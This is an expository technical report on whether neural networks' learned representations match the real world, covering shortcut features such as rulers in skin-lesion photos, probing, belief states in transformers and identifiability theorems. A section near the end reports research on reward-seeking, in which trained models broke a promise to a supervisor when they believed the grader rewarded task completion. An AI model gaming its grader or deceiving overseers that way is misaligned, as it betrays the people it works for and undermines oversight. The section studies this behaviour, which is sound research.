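# How accurately neural networks represent the world when trained on proxy objectives and finite data

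## What a learned representation is and what it would mean for it to be accurate

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. It may turn the pixel values of a photograph into the probability that the photograph shows a cancer, or turn text coded as numbers into a probability for every word that could come next. The network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, sums the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the results on. A hidden state is the list of numbers that an inner layer computes for a given input, and a network's representation is the way its hidden states encode properties of its inputs.

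A neural network's representation forms during training, without a programmer specifying it, as an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to improve a score. The score usually depends only on the network's outputs. Researchers therefore have to find out after training whether, and how closely, the hidden states correspond to anything real.

### Training, data and the process behind the data

Training usually starts from random weights and needs a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are bad and low when they are good. For a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, the usual loss on one example is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct category. The loss is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. For each weight w, gradient descent computes ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the average loss L changes as w increases. It then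 moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. A training run repeats this thousands or millions of times.

The examples used in these steps are the training data. Developers hold back other examples, the test data, because a network with enough weights can memorise its training data and be useless on anything else. Both sets usually come from one collection, split at random, so any peculiarity of the collection appears in both.

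The data-generating process is the real or simulated mechanism that produced the examples. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, distinguish the world from the data and use an observation function to map the world to the data. In their example of handwritten digits, the world contains people trying to draw particular numerals with pen and paper, the observation function covers cameras and digitisation, and the data are 784 pixel values per image. The numeral the writer had in mind is a latent variable, which is a quantity in the process that the input does not give directly. A photograph of a mole also has latent variables, including whether the cells are malignant, how wide the mole is in millimetres, and how worried the clinician was when taking the picture.

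When a latent variable is numerical, researchers often use R², the share of the variable's variance that a predictor explains, to report how well they can read it from hidden states. For example, if four moles have true widths of 2, 4, 6 and 8 mm, their mean is 5, and guessing 5 every time gives squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 9, which sum to 20. If the readings from the hidden states are 3, 4, 6 and 7, the squared errors are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which sum to 2, so R² is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. Perfect readings score 1, the constant guess scores 0, and a bad predictor can score below 0 on fresh data.

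### The classifier that responded to rulers

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell describes a network that researchers trained to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It did well on photographs like the ones it had trained on. The researchers then noticed that it was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant when a ruler was in the picture, because in their dataset "images with rulers were more likely to be malignant". This correlation arose because clinicians place rulers beside lesions to record their size and, as Attia and Mukherjee (2026) explain in *CAMEO*, they measure the lesions that worry them.

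A network already on the market had the same weakness. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added six kinds of scale bar to photographs of 130 lesions, 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas. Without a bar, the network correctly classified 87.9% of the harmless moles as benign. With four of the six kinds, that figure fell to between 43.9% and zero, at which point the network flagged every harmless mole. The share of melanomas it caught did not change significantly. Since the lesions were the same throughout, the bars must have caused the difference.

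The product's training data are proprietary, so Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, reproduced the effect with public images. They removed images of benign lesions with rulers from the training set and duplicated those of malignant lesions with rulers. They measured AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen melanoma above a randomly chosen benign lesion; guessing gives 0.5. The network scored 0.999 on plain photographs and 0.831 on the same lesions with rulers added.

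What such a network learns can differ from what its designers wanted in three ways. One is that the proxy objective, the score that training optimises, can differ from the goal. The designers want a network that judges the lesion, but the loss measures only how well its outputs match the labels on a set of photographs, however it produces them. Unlimited data would not remove this difference. If clinicians everywhere measure the lesions that worry them, a ruler in the photograph is real evidence of malignancy, and the network with the lowest achievable loss uses it. Such a network would represent something true, the clinician's suspicion, but it would repeat that suspicion to a doctor who consulted it for a second opinion.

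The gap between the sample and the world is different, because more and better data would narrow it. Suppose an irrelevant feature, such as a stray hair or a bluish tint, appears in ten training photographs, and half of all lesions are malignant. The chance that all ten photographs show malignant lesions is 1 in 1,024. Among 5,000 independent features of this kind, about five will look like perfect signs of cancer by chance. In real collections, the practices of particular clinics and the cameras they use create further correlations. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, trained a network on images from which they had removed all information about the lesion, and its accuracy was still above a benchmark based on dermatologists' performance. A network that relies on such correlations can score well on a test set from the same collection,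 because the test set shares them. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, annotated seven kinds of visual artefact in two widely used datasets and called the advantage from such correlations illusory, since it would disappear in clinical practice.

Even with a sound objective and a fair sample, training may miss the best solution available. If the ruler gives the right answer for 90% of the training set and the outline of the lesion does so for 99%, the best solution relies on the outline. But gradient descent adjusts the current weights in small steps that lower the loss, for a limited time, and it may end at weights that rely on the ruler because a ruler is easier to detect. When two rules fit the data equally well, the loss doesn't distinguish between them, and the outcome depends on the learning system's inductive bias, which is its tendency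 to prefer some equally good fits over others. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei's experiment indirectly suggests that better weights can exist than ordinary training finds. Adding a training term that discouraged the hidden states from encoding the ruler raised the same network design's score on photographs with rulers from 0.831 to 0.958, while its score on plain photographs stayed at 0.999. This shows that the design could represent the better solution, but it doesn't isolate the optimiser's effect, because the extra term changed the objective and the skewed data favoured the ruler.

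### Senses in which a representation can be accurate

In the least demanding sense, a hidden state represents a variable if someone can read the variable from it with a simple function. Researchers test this with a probe, a small predictor trained on a frozen network's hidden states. The probe must be simple because a sufficiently elaborate one could compute the variable itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. Li and colleagues add the condition that an equally simple function should not be able to read the variable from the raw input. They give the example of counts of which words occur near which others, which already contain a rough linear model of relations such as that between a country and its capital. A language model whose hidden states also contain such a model may only have preserved it from the input.

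A stronger claim is that the structure of the whole representation matches the true structure, up to a stated transformation. For example, a hidden state might consist of two numbers, h₁ = width + darkness and h₂ = width − darkness. Neither number is the mole's width or darkness, but the width is (h₁ + h₂)/2 and the darkness is (h₁ − h₂)/2, so the representation is correct up to an invertible linear transformation. When a theorem guarantees that a representation is fixed up to such a transformation, the property is called linear identifiability. The transformation has to be stated because the strength of the claim depends on it. Invertible linear maps keep straight lines straight and midpoints in the middle, though they can change units and angles. An arbitrary smooth invertible map can stretch a millimetre at one end of the scale and squeeze it at the other, so a match up to such a map is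 a much weaker claim.

A network can contain a copy of the world's state without having learned to infer it. Li and colleagues cite a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens about systems whose state takes n numbers to describe. Under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity contain a smoothly deformed copy of the full state. A network trained on long sequences of such measurements could simply pass that copy along from its input.

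Static correspondence does not guarantee that the representation changes over time as the world does. If F is the rule that takes the true state s to the next one, and e encodes a state as a hidden state, then the network also needs an update rule U such that U(e(s)) = e(F(s)). In other words, encoding the present state and then updating it must give the same result as encoding the next state. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a scheme by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas that ranks models by the questions they can answer. A lookup table holds memorised answers to a fixed set of questions. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Of the four, only a gravitational simulator can work out what would happen if the Sun were heavier.

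A probe can recover information from a network that the network doesn't use. Suppose a skin classifier's last hidden state holds two numbers, the width of the lesion and the presence of a ruler, and its output layer gives the width a weight of zero. A probe recovers the width with an R² of 1, but changing the width inside the network doesn't change the diagnosis. To test whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers make an intervention, a deliberate change to a hidden state, and observe the output. Li and colleagues describe an early success with a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when its developers held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

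Finally, a representation can be accurate on familiar data and fail under distribution shift, a change between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets later. The added rulers were one such shift. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes another example, a language model that gives directions in Manhattan. Its directions between any two points were nearly perfect, but its performance collapsed when researchers at Harvard and MIT blocked 1% of the streets at random. The magazine concludes that the model had no coherent street map. That is plausible, because a consistent map makes detours easy, but the model could also have had a good map and used it poorly. Nor do its good directions before the closures show by themselves that it had a map. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly,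 and few people would say that it had a model of the game.

### The dispute over "world model"

Much of the debate about accuracy uses the term "world model". The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out actions before taking them. AI researchers adopted the idea, largely gave up on hand-built versions in the 1980s, and returned to it with deep learning. They have not agreed on what the term covers. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, quoted in Fortune (2026), said that a video generator, a language model improvising a game and a physics engine "all go by the same name". World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), an essay by Li and her company's team, sorts world models by function: renderers produce images, simulators reproduce the physical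 structure of a world, and planners work out what to do.

Researchers disagree about where a world model is located. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg place it inside the network. They use the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose camera sees a living room. The network contains a world model if a simple function of its hidden state gives the robot's situation on a floor plan, and the result matches what a person would get by simplifying the real room directly. In symbols, φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α, where α turns the world into data, f₁ is the network's computation up to the hidden state, g reads the hidden state, and φ is the direct simplification. They call the model emergent if no equally simple function could read it off the output, meaning that the task did not require the network to learn it. They call it local if it holds only for some situations, and they suspect that researchers will find at most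 local models in general-purpose systems. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, also look inside the network, but their definition includes the rules by which states change.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, the world model is usually a whole trained component. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) gives its standard form as three probability distributions: p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) for the next state given the current state and an action, p(oₜ | sₜ) for what the agent observes, and p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ) for the reward. It adds that many tasks fit these formulas but don't serve the purpose of a world model. Li and colleagues remark that the well-known systems called world models in this field need not contain a world model in the sense Li and colleagues use.

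Researchers also differ on whether a world model must predict the effects of actions. Li and colleagues leave actions for later work. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotics, reports that the chip company NVIDIA applies the term to systems that learn how an environment behaves and generate videos of it, while other groups require the system to predict what happens given an action, sometimes in latent representations instead of images. *World Models* (2026), another survey, proposes splitting the term into "predictive world models", which forecast the results of actions and support decisions, and "generative world simulators", which produce realistic footage, with or without interactive control. *WorldFoundry* (2026) requires a persistent state inferred from observations, forward simulation of that state, and futures that respond to actions. A network that tracks a board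 game in its hidden states could meet Li and colleagues' definition but not *WorldFoundry*'s, since Li and colleagues don't require it to simulate a move.

Researchers also disagree about how to judge a world model. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, judge it by the quality of the decisions it makes possible. They distinguish systems that predict one step, simulate many steps under the laws of their domain, or revise their own model when its predictions fail. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines a world model as a compressed model of how physical states change, built with finite computing resources, and prioritizes understanding the present situation over predicting the next one. It objects that Fei-Fei Li's categories classify systems by their outputs, because one internal representation could be used to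 produce images, states and plans. It also disagrees with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who holds that reconstructing pixels wastes a network's capacity. The laboratory accepts that perfect pixels are the wrong goal but values reconstruction as a way to find out what a representation has lost.

Most definitions based on a network's internals require a representation from which the state of the data-generating process can be reconstructed and, for agents, a learned rule for how that state changes. In this report, "world model" without qualification has this meaning. The definition is deliberately modest, and Gupta and Pruthi argue that even their richer version falls short of understanding. They use a thought experiment from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which a huge arrangement of dominoes tests whether a number is prime. For the input 641, a model could track every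 domino and predict every fall without representing the fact that 641 is prime, which is why one particular domino never falls. One could add primality to the list of states, but Gupta and Pruthi reply that a framework that can add any concept it needs explains less and is harder to refute.

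## What the training objective rewards a network for representing

Language models are trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Their loss, cross-entropy, is the classifier's −log p averaged over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Making the predictions that score best can require information that no single token reveals about the process that produced the text, even though the loss has no term for that process.

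### True probabilities minimise cross-entropy

Suppose that in some context the next token is "a" with probability 0.7 and "b" with probability 0.3, and a network gives "a" probability p and "b" probability 1 − p. Its expected loss is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The loss is 0.611 nats when p matches the true probability of 0.7, and it rises to 0.693 if the network is underconfident at p = 0.5 and to 0.765 if it is overconfident at p = 0.9.

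The same holds for any number of tokens. If qᵢ is the true probability of token i and pᵢ the predicted one, then

−Σ qᵢ log pᵢ = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ + Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ).

The term −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ is the entropy of the data, which no network can change. The term Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) is the relative entropy, the extra loss from predicting p when the truth is q. For every positive x, log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Substituting pᵢ/qᵢ for x, multiplying by qᵢ and summing over i gives Σ qᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≤ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) = 0. The relative entropy is the negative of the left-hand side, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when every predicted probability equals the true one. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

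Some reasonable-looking losses are not lowest when the network predicts the true probability. Suppose the next token is "a" 70% of the time and "b" otherwise, and the network gives "a" a probability of p. If the loss were the distance between p and the outcome, with "a" counted as 1 and "b" as 0, the expected loss would be 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p. That is lowest at p = 1, so training would push the network towards certainty that the next token is "a", even though it is "b" 30% of the time.

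"True" here means true of the process that produced the training data, including its rulers and its clinics' habits. The result also applies only to a network's outputs at the exact minimum of the loss.

### Predicting a sequence requires a belief state

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The next-token losses therefore add up to the negative log of the probability the network gave the whole sequence. Their expected sum is lowest when every prediction uses all the relevant information in the earlier tokens.

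Suppose a process has two states, A and B. At each step it emits the token "a" with probability 0.8 if it is in A and 0.3 if it is in B, and otherwise emits "b". It then switches states with probability 0.1. An observer sees only the tokens and initially considers A and B equally likely, so it assigns probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 to the first token being "a".

If the first token is "a", Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.4/0.55 = 0.727 that the process was in A. The process may have switched since, so the probability that it is in A now is 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682. The probability that the next token is "a" is therefore 0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3 = 0.641. A predictor that ignored the first token and still gave "a" a probability of 0.55 would have an expected loss of 0.670 nats on the second token, compared with 0.653 for the correct prediction.

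The observer has to take the order of the tokens into account, because a recent token carries more information about the present state than an older one. The next token is "a" with probability 0.502 after "ab" and 0.553 after "ba". But the observer doesn't have to store the history, because the probability that the process is now in A sums up everything in the past that bears on the future, and the observer can update it one token at a time. This is the belief state, the probability distribution over a hidden process's states given everything observed so far.

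*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the update for any number of states as η′ = ηTₓ/(ηTₓ1). η is the list of current state probabilities, and η′ is the updated list. The entry in row i and column j of the table Tₓ is the probability that a process in state i emits token x and moves to state j. The 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries in ηTₓ, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For the token "a" in the two-state process, the rows of the table are (0.72, 0.08) and (0.03, 0.27). If η is (0.5, 0.5), the numerator is (0.375, 0.175), and dividing by its sum, 0.55, again gives 0.682 for A.

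In this process the next token is "a" with probability 0.3 + 0.5b, where b is the belief in A, so anyone who knows the prediction can work out the belief. In other processes the belief contains information that the next-token prediction doesn't. Shai and colleagues describe one that cycles through a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" can conclude that the random digit comes next, followed by a 0. An observer who sees "10" can't tell which of the two digits was the random one. Both observers should predict 0 or 1 with equal probability for the next digit. The digit after that is certain to be 0 for the observer who saw "01", but has only a 25% chance of being 0 for the one who saw "10".

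A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps only its hidden state, so it has to encode "01" and "10" differently as soon as it has read them, or its loss rises one step later. The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has less need to do this because it can use all earlier tokens at every step. In principle, it could represent only the next prediction at each position and compute the rest when needed. Whether transformers represent belief states is therefore an empirical question.

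### Belief states in trained transformers

In a transformer, each position in the text has a list of numbers, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens. A belief about which state the process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and the beliefs produced by all possible sequences form a fractal. The researchers used linear regression to fit a two-dimensional projection of the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the correct beliefs, and the projection reproduced the fractal.

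A regression on 64 numbers might find a pattern that isn't there, so the paper includes controls. When the beliefs were shuffled among the input sequences, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle. A regression fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. The fractal was also absent at the start of training and emerged gradually as the loss fell.

Mess3 is a poor test of whether a transformer represents more than its next prediction, because different beliefs there lead to different predictions. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. For every pair of belief states, they compared the distance between the network's representations with the distance between the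 beliefs themselves and found an R² of 0.95. When they used the distance between next-token predictions instead of beliefs, R² was 0.31. The network thus encoded distinctions that its current output didn't need. The full geometry appeared only when they combined the residual streams of all layers. It was missing from the last layer, where only the information that determines the output is needed.

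The architecture also affects the intermediate steps. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3. Bayes' rule computes each belief from the one before, but attention, the component that moves information between positions, adds up contributions from all earlier positions at once. The researchers therefore predicted that attention would start from the belief an observer has before seeing anything and add a separate correction for each token, with smaller corrections for more distant tokens. In the two-state process, such a sum gives a belief in A of 0.827 after "aa", whereas the correct figure is 0.781. After attention, the transformer's hidden states formed a fractal of the predicted shape, which differed from the true belief geometry. A small feedforward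 network then transformed the fractal to closely match the true geometry.

These results come from small networks and artificial processes whose transition tables the researchers knew. They show that next-token training can produce belief states, in some cases with detail that isn't needed to predict the next token. Nobody has a transition table for the process behind human writing, so researchers can't run the same comparison on a large language model trained on ordinary text.

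### Representing a world in parts

A full belief state quickly becomes too large to store as the number of parts in the world grows. A world of five parts with three states each has 3⁵ = 243 joint states, and a belief about them takes 242 numbers, since the probabilities sum to 1. If the parts are independent, an observer can store a separate belief about each one, which takes two numbers per part, or ten in all.

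In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which of these representations a transformer learns. They ran five processes in parallel. Three were versions of Mess3, and two were modelled on a quantum bit. No finite set of ordinary states can generate the quantum-based processes, but the predictive state of each, like that of Mess3, takes two numbers to describe. Each combination of the five outputs became one of 432 tokens, and a token's number did not reveal that it stood for five separate outputs.

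By the end of training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the final hidden states, whereas a joint representation would have needed about 135. The parts of the hidden state that varied with different processes were also nearly perpendicular to each other. Transformers with 480-dimensional hidden states, wide enough for the full joint belief, gave similar results, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain the compression.

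Keeping a separate belief about each part loses no information as long as the parts are independent given the tokens seen so far, even if one part influences another's output. Otherwise, it loses the correlation between the parts. For example, if an observer knows that two switches are in the same position but not whether they are on or off, separate beliefs give each switch a 0.5 probability of being on. Together, these beliefs assign a probability of 0.25 to each of the four combinations, including the two that are impossible. The lost information is the relative entropy between the joint belief and the product of the separate ones, which here is log 2, or 0.693 nats. The loss on the next token rises by at most this amount, and doesn't rise at all if that token doesn't depend on how the switches are related.

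Shai and colleagues replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones to see what training does when representing the processes separately makes predictions less accurate. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, so beliefs about the different processes become linked. If a token looks very unlikely given what is known about one process, it is probably noise, and so is no evidence about the other four. The best predictor has to track these links. At every noise level up to 50%, the transformers first settled into about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With little noise they stayed close to that number, and with more noise they slowly came to use more dimensions.

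The researchers call this an inductive bias towards factoring. The low-noise results support that interpretation, since the networks kept a factored representation even though it lost some information. The early collapse at high noise is weaker evidence. Learning separate beliefs may reduce the loss most early in training, in which case the order of learning would reflect how features compete during gradient descent rather than a bias towards factoring. Recurrent networks also came closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one, though less sharply. In one of them, it took 16 dimensions to account for 95% of the variance.

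A network that factors a world into parts can represent every part correctly and still misrepresent how the parts relate to each other.

### Information that the loss barely rewards

The theory of optimal prediction describes a network at the lowest possible loss. A network slightly above that minimum can entirely lack a variable that improves predictions only a little. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) distinguishes reachability, admission and assignment. A variable is reachable if the training signals contain enough information to identify it, and training has admitted it if a simple probe can recover it from the hidden states well enough to pass a set threshold. Assignment is which source of information the network relies on when several would work.

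What a network represents depends partly on how many independent quantities it has to predict. Suppose its only target is the sum of a mole's width and darkness. It can achieve a perfect score with a hidden state that contains only the sum, so a wide pale mole and a narrow dark one can produce the same hidden state. Adding the difference between width and darkness as a second target would require the network to distinguish the two moles, whereas doubling the weight of the first target in the loss would not.

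Vakalis calls the number of independent predictions the supervision rank. If L is the list of relevant variables, Σ_L their covariance matrix and Y = UᵀL the list of targets, each a weighted sum of those variables, then

r_sup = rank(Cov(Y)) = rank(UᵀΣ_L U).

Training adds up the errors on all the targets, so the loss is a single number whatever the rank. Relatedly, theorems that guarantee recovery of the true variables often assume that the targets vary in enough independent ways.

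Vakalis tested the idea on a system modelled on DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning agent that learns a compressed state by reconstructing what it observes and predicting rewards. The inputs were images that depended on four slowly changing variables and a distractor that varied much more. A linear function could recover the four variables from the images with an R² of about 0.85, so the information was available. When the network was trained to predict a single weighted sum of the four variables, a probe recovered them from its hidden state with an R² of 0.10. When it was trained to predict all four, the R² was 0.765.

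That comparison also changed the form of the prediction component and the way the targets were encoded, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rank. A cleaner experiment varied only the number of independent targets, from one to four. The network represented as many variables as there were targets, and giving a single target more weight didn't add any. This pattern applies only to variables the network hasn't already learned from another source. In another environment, where every observation plainly showed all four variables, the network learned to represent them all by reconstructing its input, with no reward to predict.

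A network trained on next-token prediction can fail to represent a variable even when its input contains enough information to recover it. Vakalis built an environment in which a hidden coefficient, constant within each episode, set how strongly each value of a signal depended on the one before. No single frame revealed the coefficient, but a simple regression on products of successive frames recovered it with an R² of 0.81. In five models trained only to predict the next token, probes for the coefficient did no better than on shuffled data at any layer or time tested.

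Vakalis then calculated that using the coefficient as well as possible would have lowered the loss by 0.041 to 0.045 nats, or 0.32% to 0.35% of the total. The same design could represent the coefficient when Vakalis added a component that had to predict it, reaching an R² of 0.78 in the hidden state. In a second run, the model memorised its training episodes instead, and R² reached 0.73 only after Vakalis multiplied the weight of the added target by ten. The analysis was exploratory and covered one environment, and a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent. But in this case, the models came within half a per cent of the best possible loss with no detectable trace of a variable that an ideal observer would infer.

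When a variable is available from two sources, the loss is a poor predictor of which one the network will use. In another experiment, Vakalis let a network either read a parameter directly from single frames or infer it from how the system responded to known inputs over time. Vakalis measured how much the loss rose without each source, and predicted that the network would rely on the one whose removal raised it more. The network relied on the single frames in every run, even when removing the responses raised the loss more. Yet when Vakalis removed the cue from the frames during training, the network learned the parameter from the responses, with an R² of 0.90. Chance also affects what a network learns, since nine of twenty runs with the same design and data passed the threshold in a setting where the temporal source was barely learnable.

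Which source a network uses affects how it behaves under distribution shift. A network that reads the parameter from the frames will get it wrong if a new camera changes their appearance, even if the slower evidence is still there. Vakalis's experiments don't explain why the network came to rely on the frames, but accounts of how features compete during training offer several possible explanations.

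### Training against a grader

Many language models go through a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be another network or a program that runs tests. The expected reward is Σ π(y)r(y), where π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y and r(y) is its score. Like the distance-based loss above, this is linear in the probabilities, so it is highest when the model always gives the answer with the best expected score. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and "a" is correct 70% of the time and "b" the other 30%. A model that always answers "a" averages 0.7, while one that answers "a" 70% of the time and "b" 30% of the time averages 0.58. Unless the grader applies a proper score, the reward does not favor outputting true probabilities.

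Information about what the grader will score highly does raise the reward, and that can include a representation of the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses "reward-seeking" to mean the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that pursues the developers' aims, so training can't distinguish between them.

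Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated them by changing what models believed. They used checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a company leadership that preferred honesty, while the other's reversed these preferences. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

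Greater sensitivity to any newly learned preference could have produced the same change. Højmark and colleagues tested this using harmless choices of coding style, averaging the results over 14 evaluations. As training continued, the models sided more with the grader against users, company leadership and a fictional EU law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other parties against each other. Training therefore probably strengthened the influence of beliefs about the grader in particular, at least in coding, the main setting they tested. They also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which altering an internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward during training.

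Reward-seeking may spread during training because it is useful in so many settings. Working out what the grader rewards can help on every kind of programming problem, while a trick specific to one kind earns reward only there. Such arguments are still mostly qualitative, but Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives researchers a way to test them by presenting a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. A toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL* leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

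If that is right, adding more kinds of tasks, a common remedy for narrow shortcuts, could strengthen this broader one. The evidence from trained models is mixed. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks. The two models differ in too many ways to show whether the variety of training explains the different results.

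## When training provably recovers the true variables

At the exact minimum of cross-entropy, a network's predictions equal the true probabilities. Whether its hidden states also match the true latent variables depends on how many different representations could produce those predictions, which is the question of identifiability. Linear identifiability holds if all such representations are invertible linear transformations of one another. If they can differ in more complicated ways, minimizing the loss gives no reason to expect the network to learn the correct one.

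### Representations that make identical predictions

Most language models and classifiers compute their probabilities in the same way at the last step. The network turns an input x into a final hidden state f(x), a list of M numbers, and stores another list of M numbers, g(y), for each possible output y. The dot product f(x)·g(y), found by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products, is the output's score, or logit. The probabilities are

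p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all outputs y′.

This formula does not determine f and g uniquely. Doubling every f(x) and halving every g(y) changes no logit, and more generally, neither does replacing f with Af and g with (A⁻¹)ᵀg for any invertible matrix A. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that, under a diversity condition, f is determined up to such a matrix A. The condition requires M + 1 outputs, including a reference y₀, for which the M differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent. The hidden states must also vary in M independent directions.

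Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, set out the proof. Suppose that two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), always give the same probabilities. Taking logarithms gives

f(x)·g(y) − log Z(x) = f′(x)·g′(y) − log Z′(x),

where Z and Z′ are the two denominators. They don't depend on y, so subtracting the same equation for y₀ removes them:

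f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

Each side is now the log odds of y against y₀. The diversity condition supplies M outputs for which to write this equation. If the differences g(y) − g(y₀) form the columns of a square matrix L, and the corresponding differences for g′ form L′, the M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). The columns of L are independent, so L has an inverse, and

f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (L⁻¹)ᵀL′ᵀ.

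The same A works for every input. It must be invertible, because otherwise f(x) could not vary in all M directions.

*All or None* (2024) gives a small example without diversity. Three outputs have the vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose differences all lie along the second axis. The first number in the hidden state adds the same amount to all three logits, so it cancels out of the probabilities. A second model can add a cosine wave to that number and still make identical predictions, even though no linear map relates the two representations.

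Language models meet the condition easily. GPT-2, for example, has far more tokens (about 50,000) than dimensions. A skin classifier with two categories has only one difference vector, so it meets the condition only if its final hidden state is a single number.

### Agreement with the world

The theorem relates two models to each other but not to the data-generating process. Two skin classifiers trained on the same skewed photographs could have linearly equivalent hidden states that both encode the ruler. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes two properties. A training method has statistical identifiability if every run that reaches the minimum ends with the same representation, up to a simple transformation. It has structural identifiability if that representation also matches latent variables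 of the data-generating process.

Nelson and colleagues also extend statistical identifiability to earlier layers, which the theorem above doesn't cover. They assume that training fixes the network's outputs and that the later layers roughly preserve distances. If those layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, where L is now a number, the representations from two runs agree up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²). The square root rises quickly, from 0 when L is 0 to 0.46 when L is 0.1. The condition is hard to check in a real network, though several common techniques for stabilising training push networks towards it.

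Structural identifiability needs further assumptions because observations alone can't determine the latent variables. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) use an older result to explain why in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* An invertible function can turn any continuous latent variables into independent Gaussian (bell-curve) ones. Rotating these and then applying the function's inverse produces new variables with the same distribution as the true ones. The new variables explain the observations equally well, but each can be a mixture of the originals.

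### Worlds made of clusters

One solution is to assume that the world's probabilities have the form exp(f(x)·g(y)). The true variables can then serve as one of the two models in the theorem, and a network that predicts perfectly as the other.

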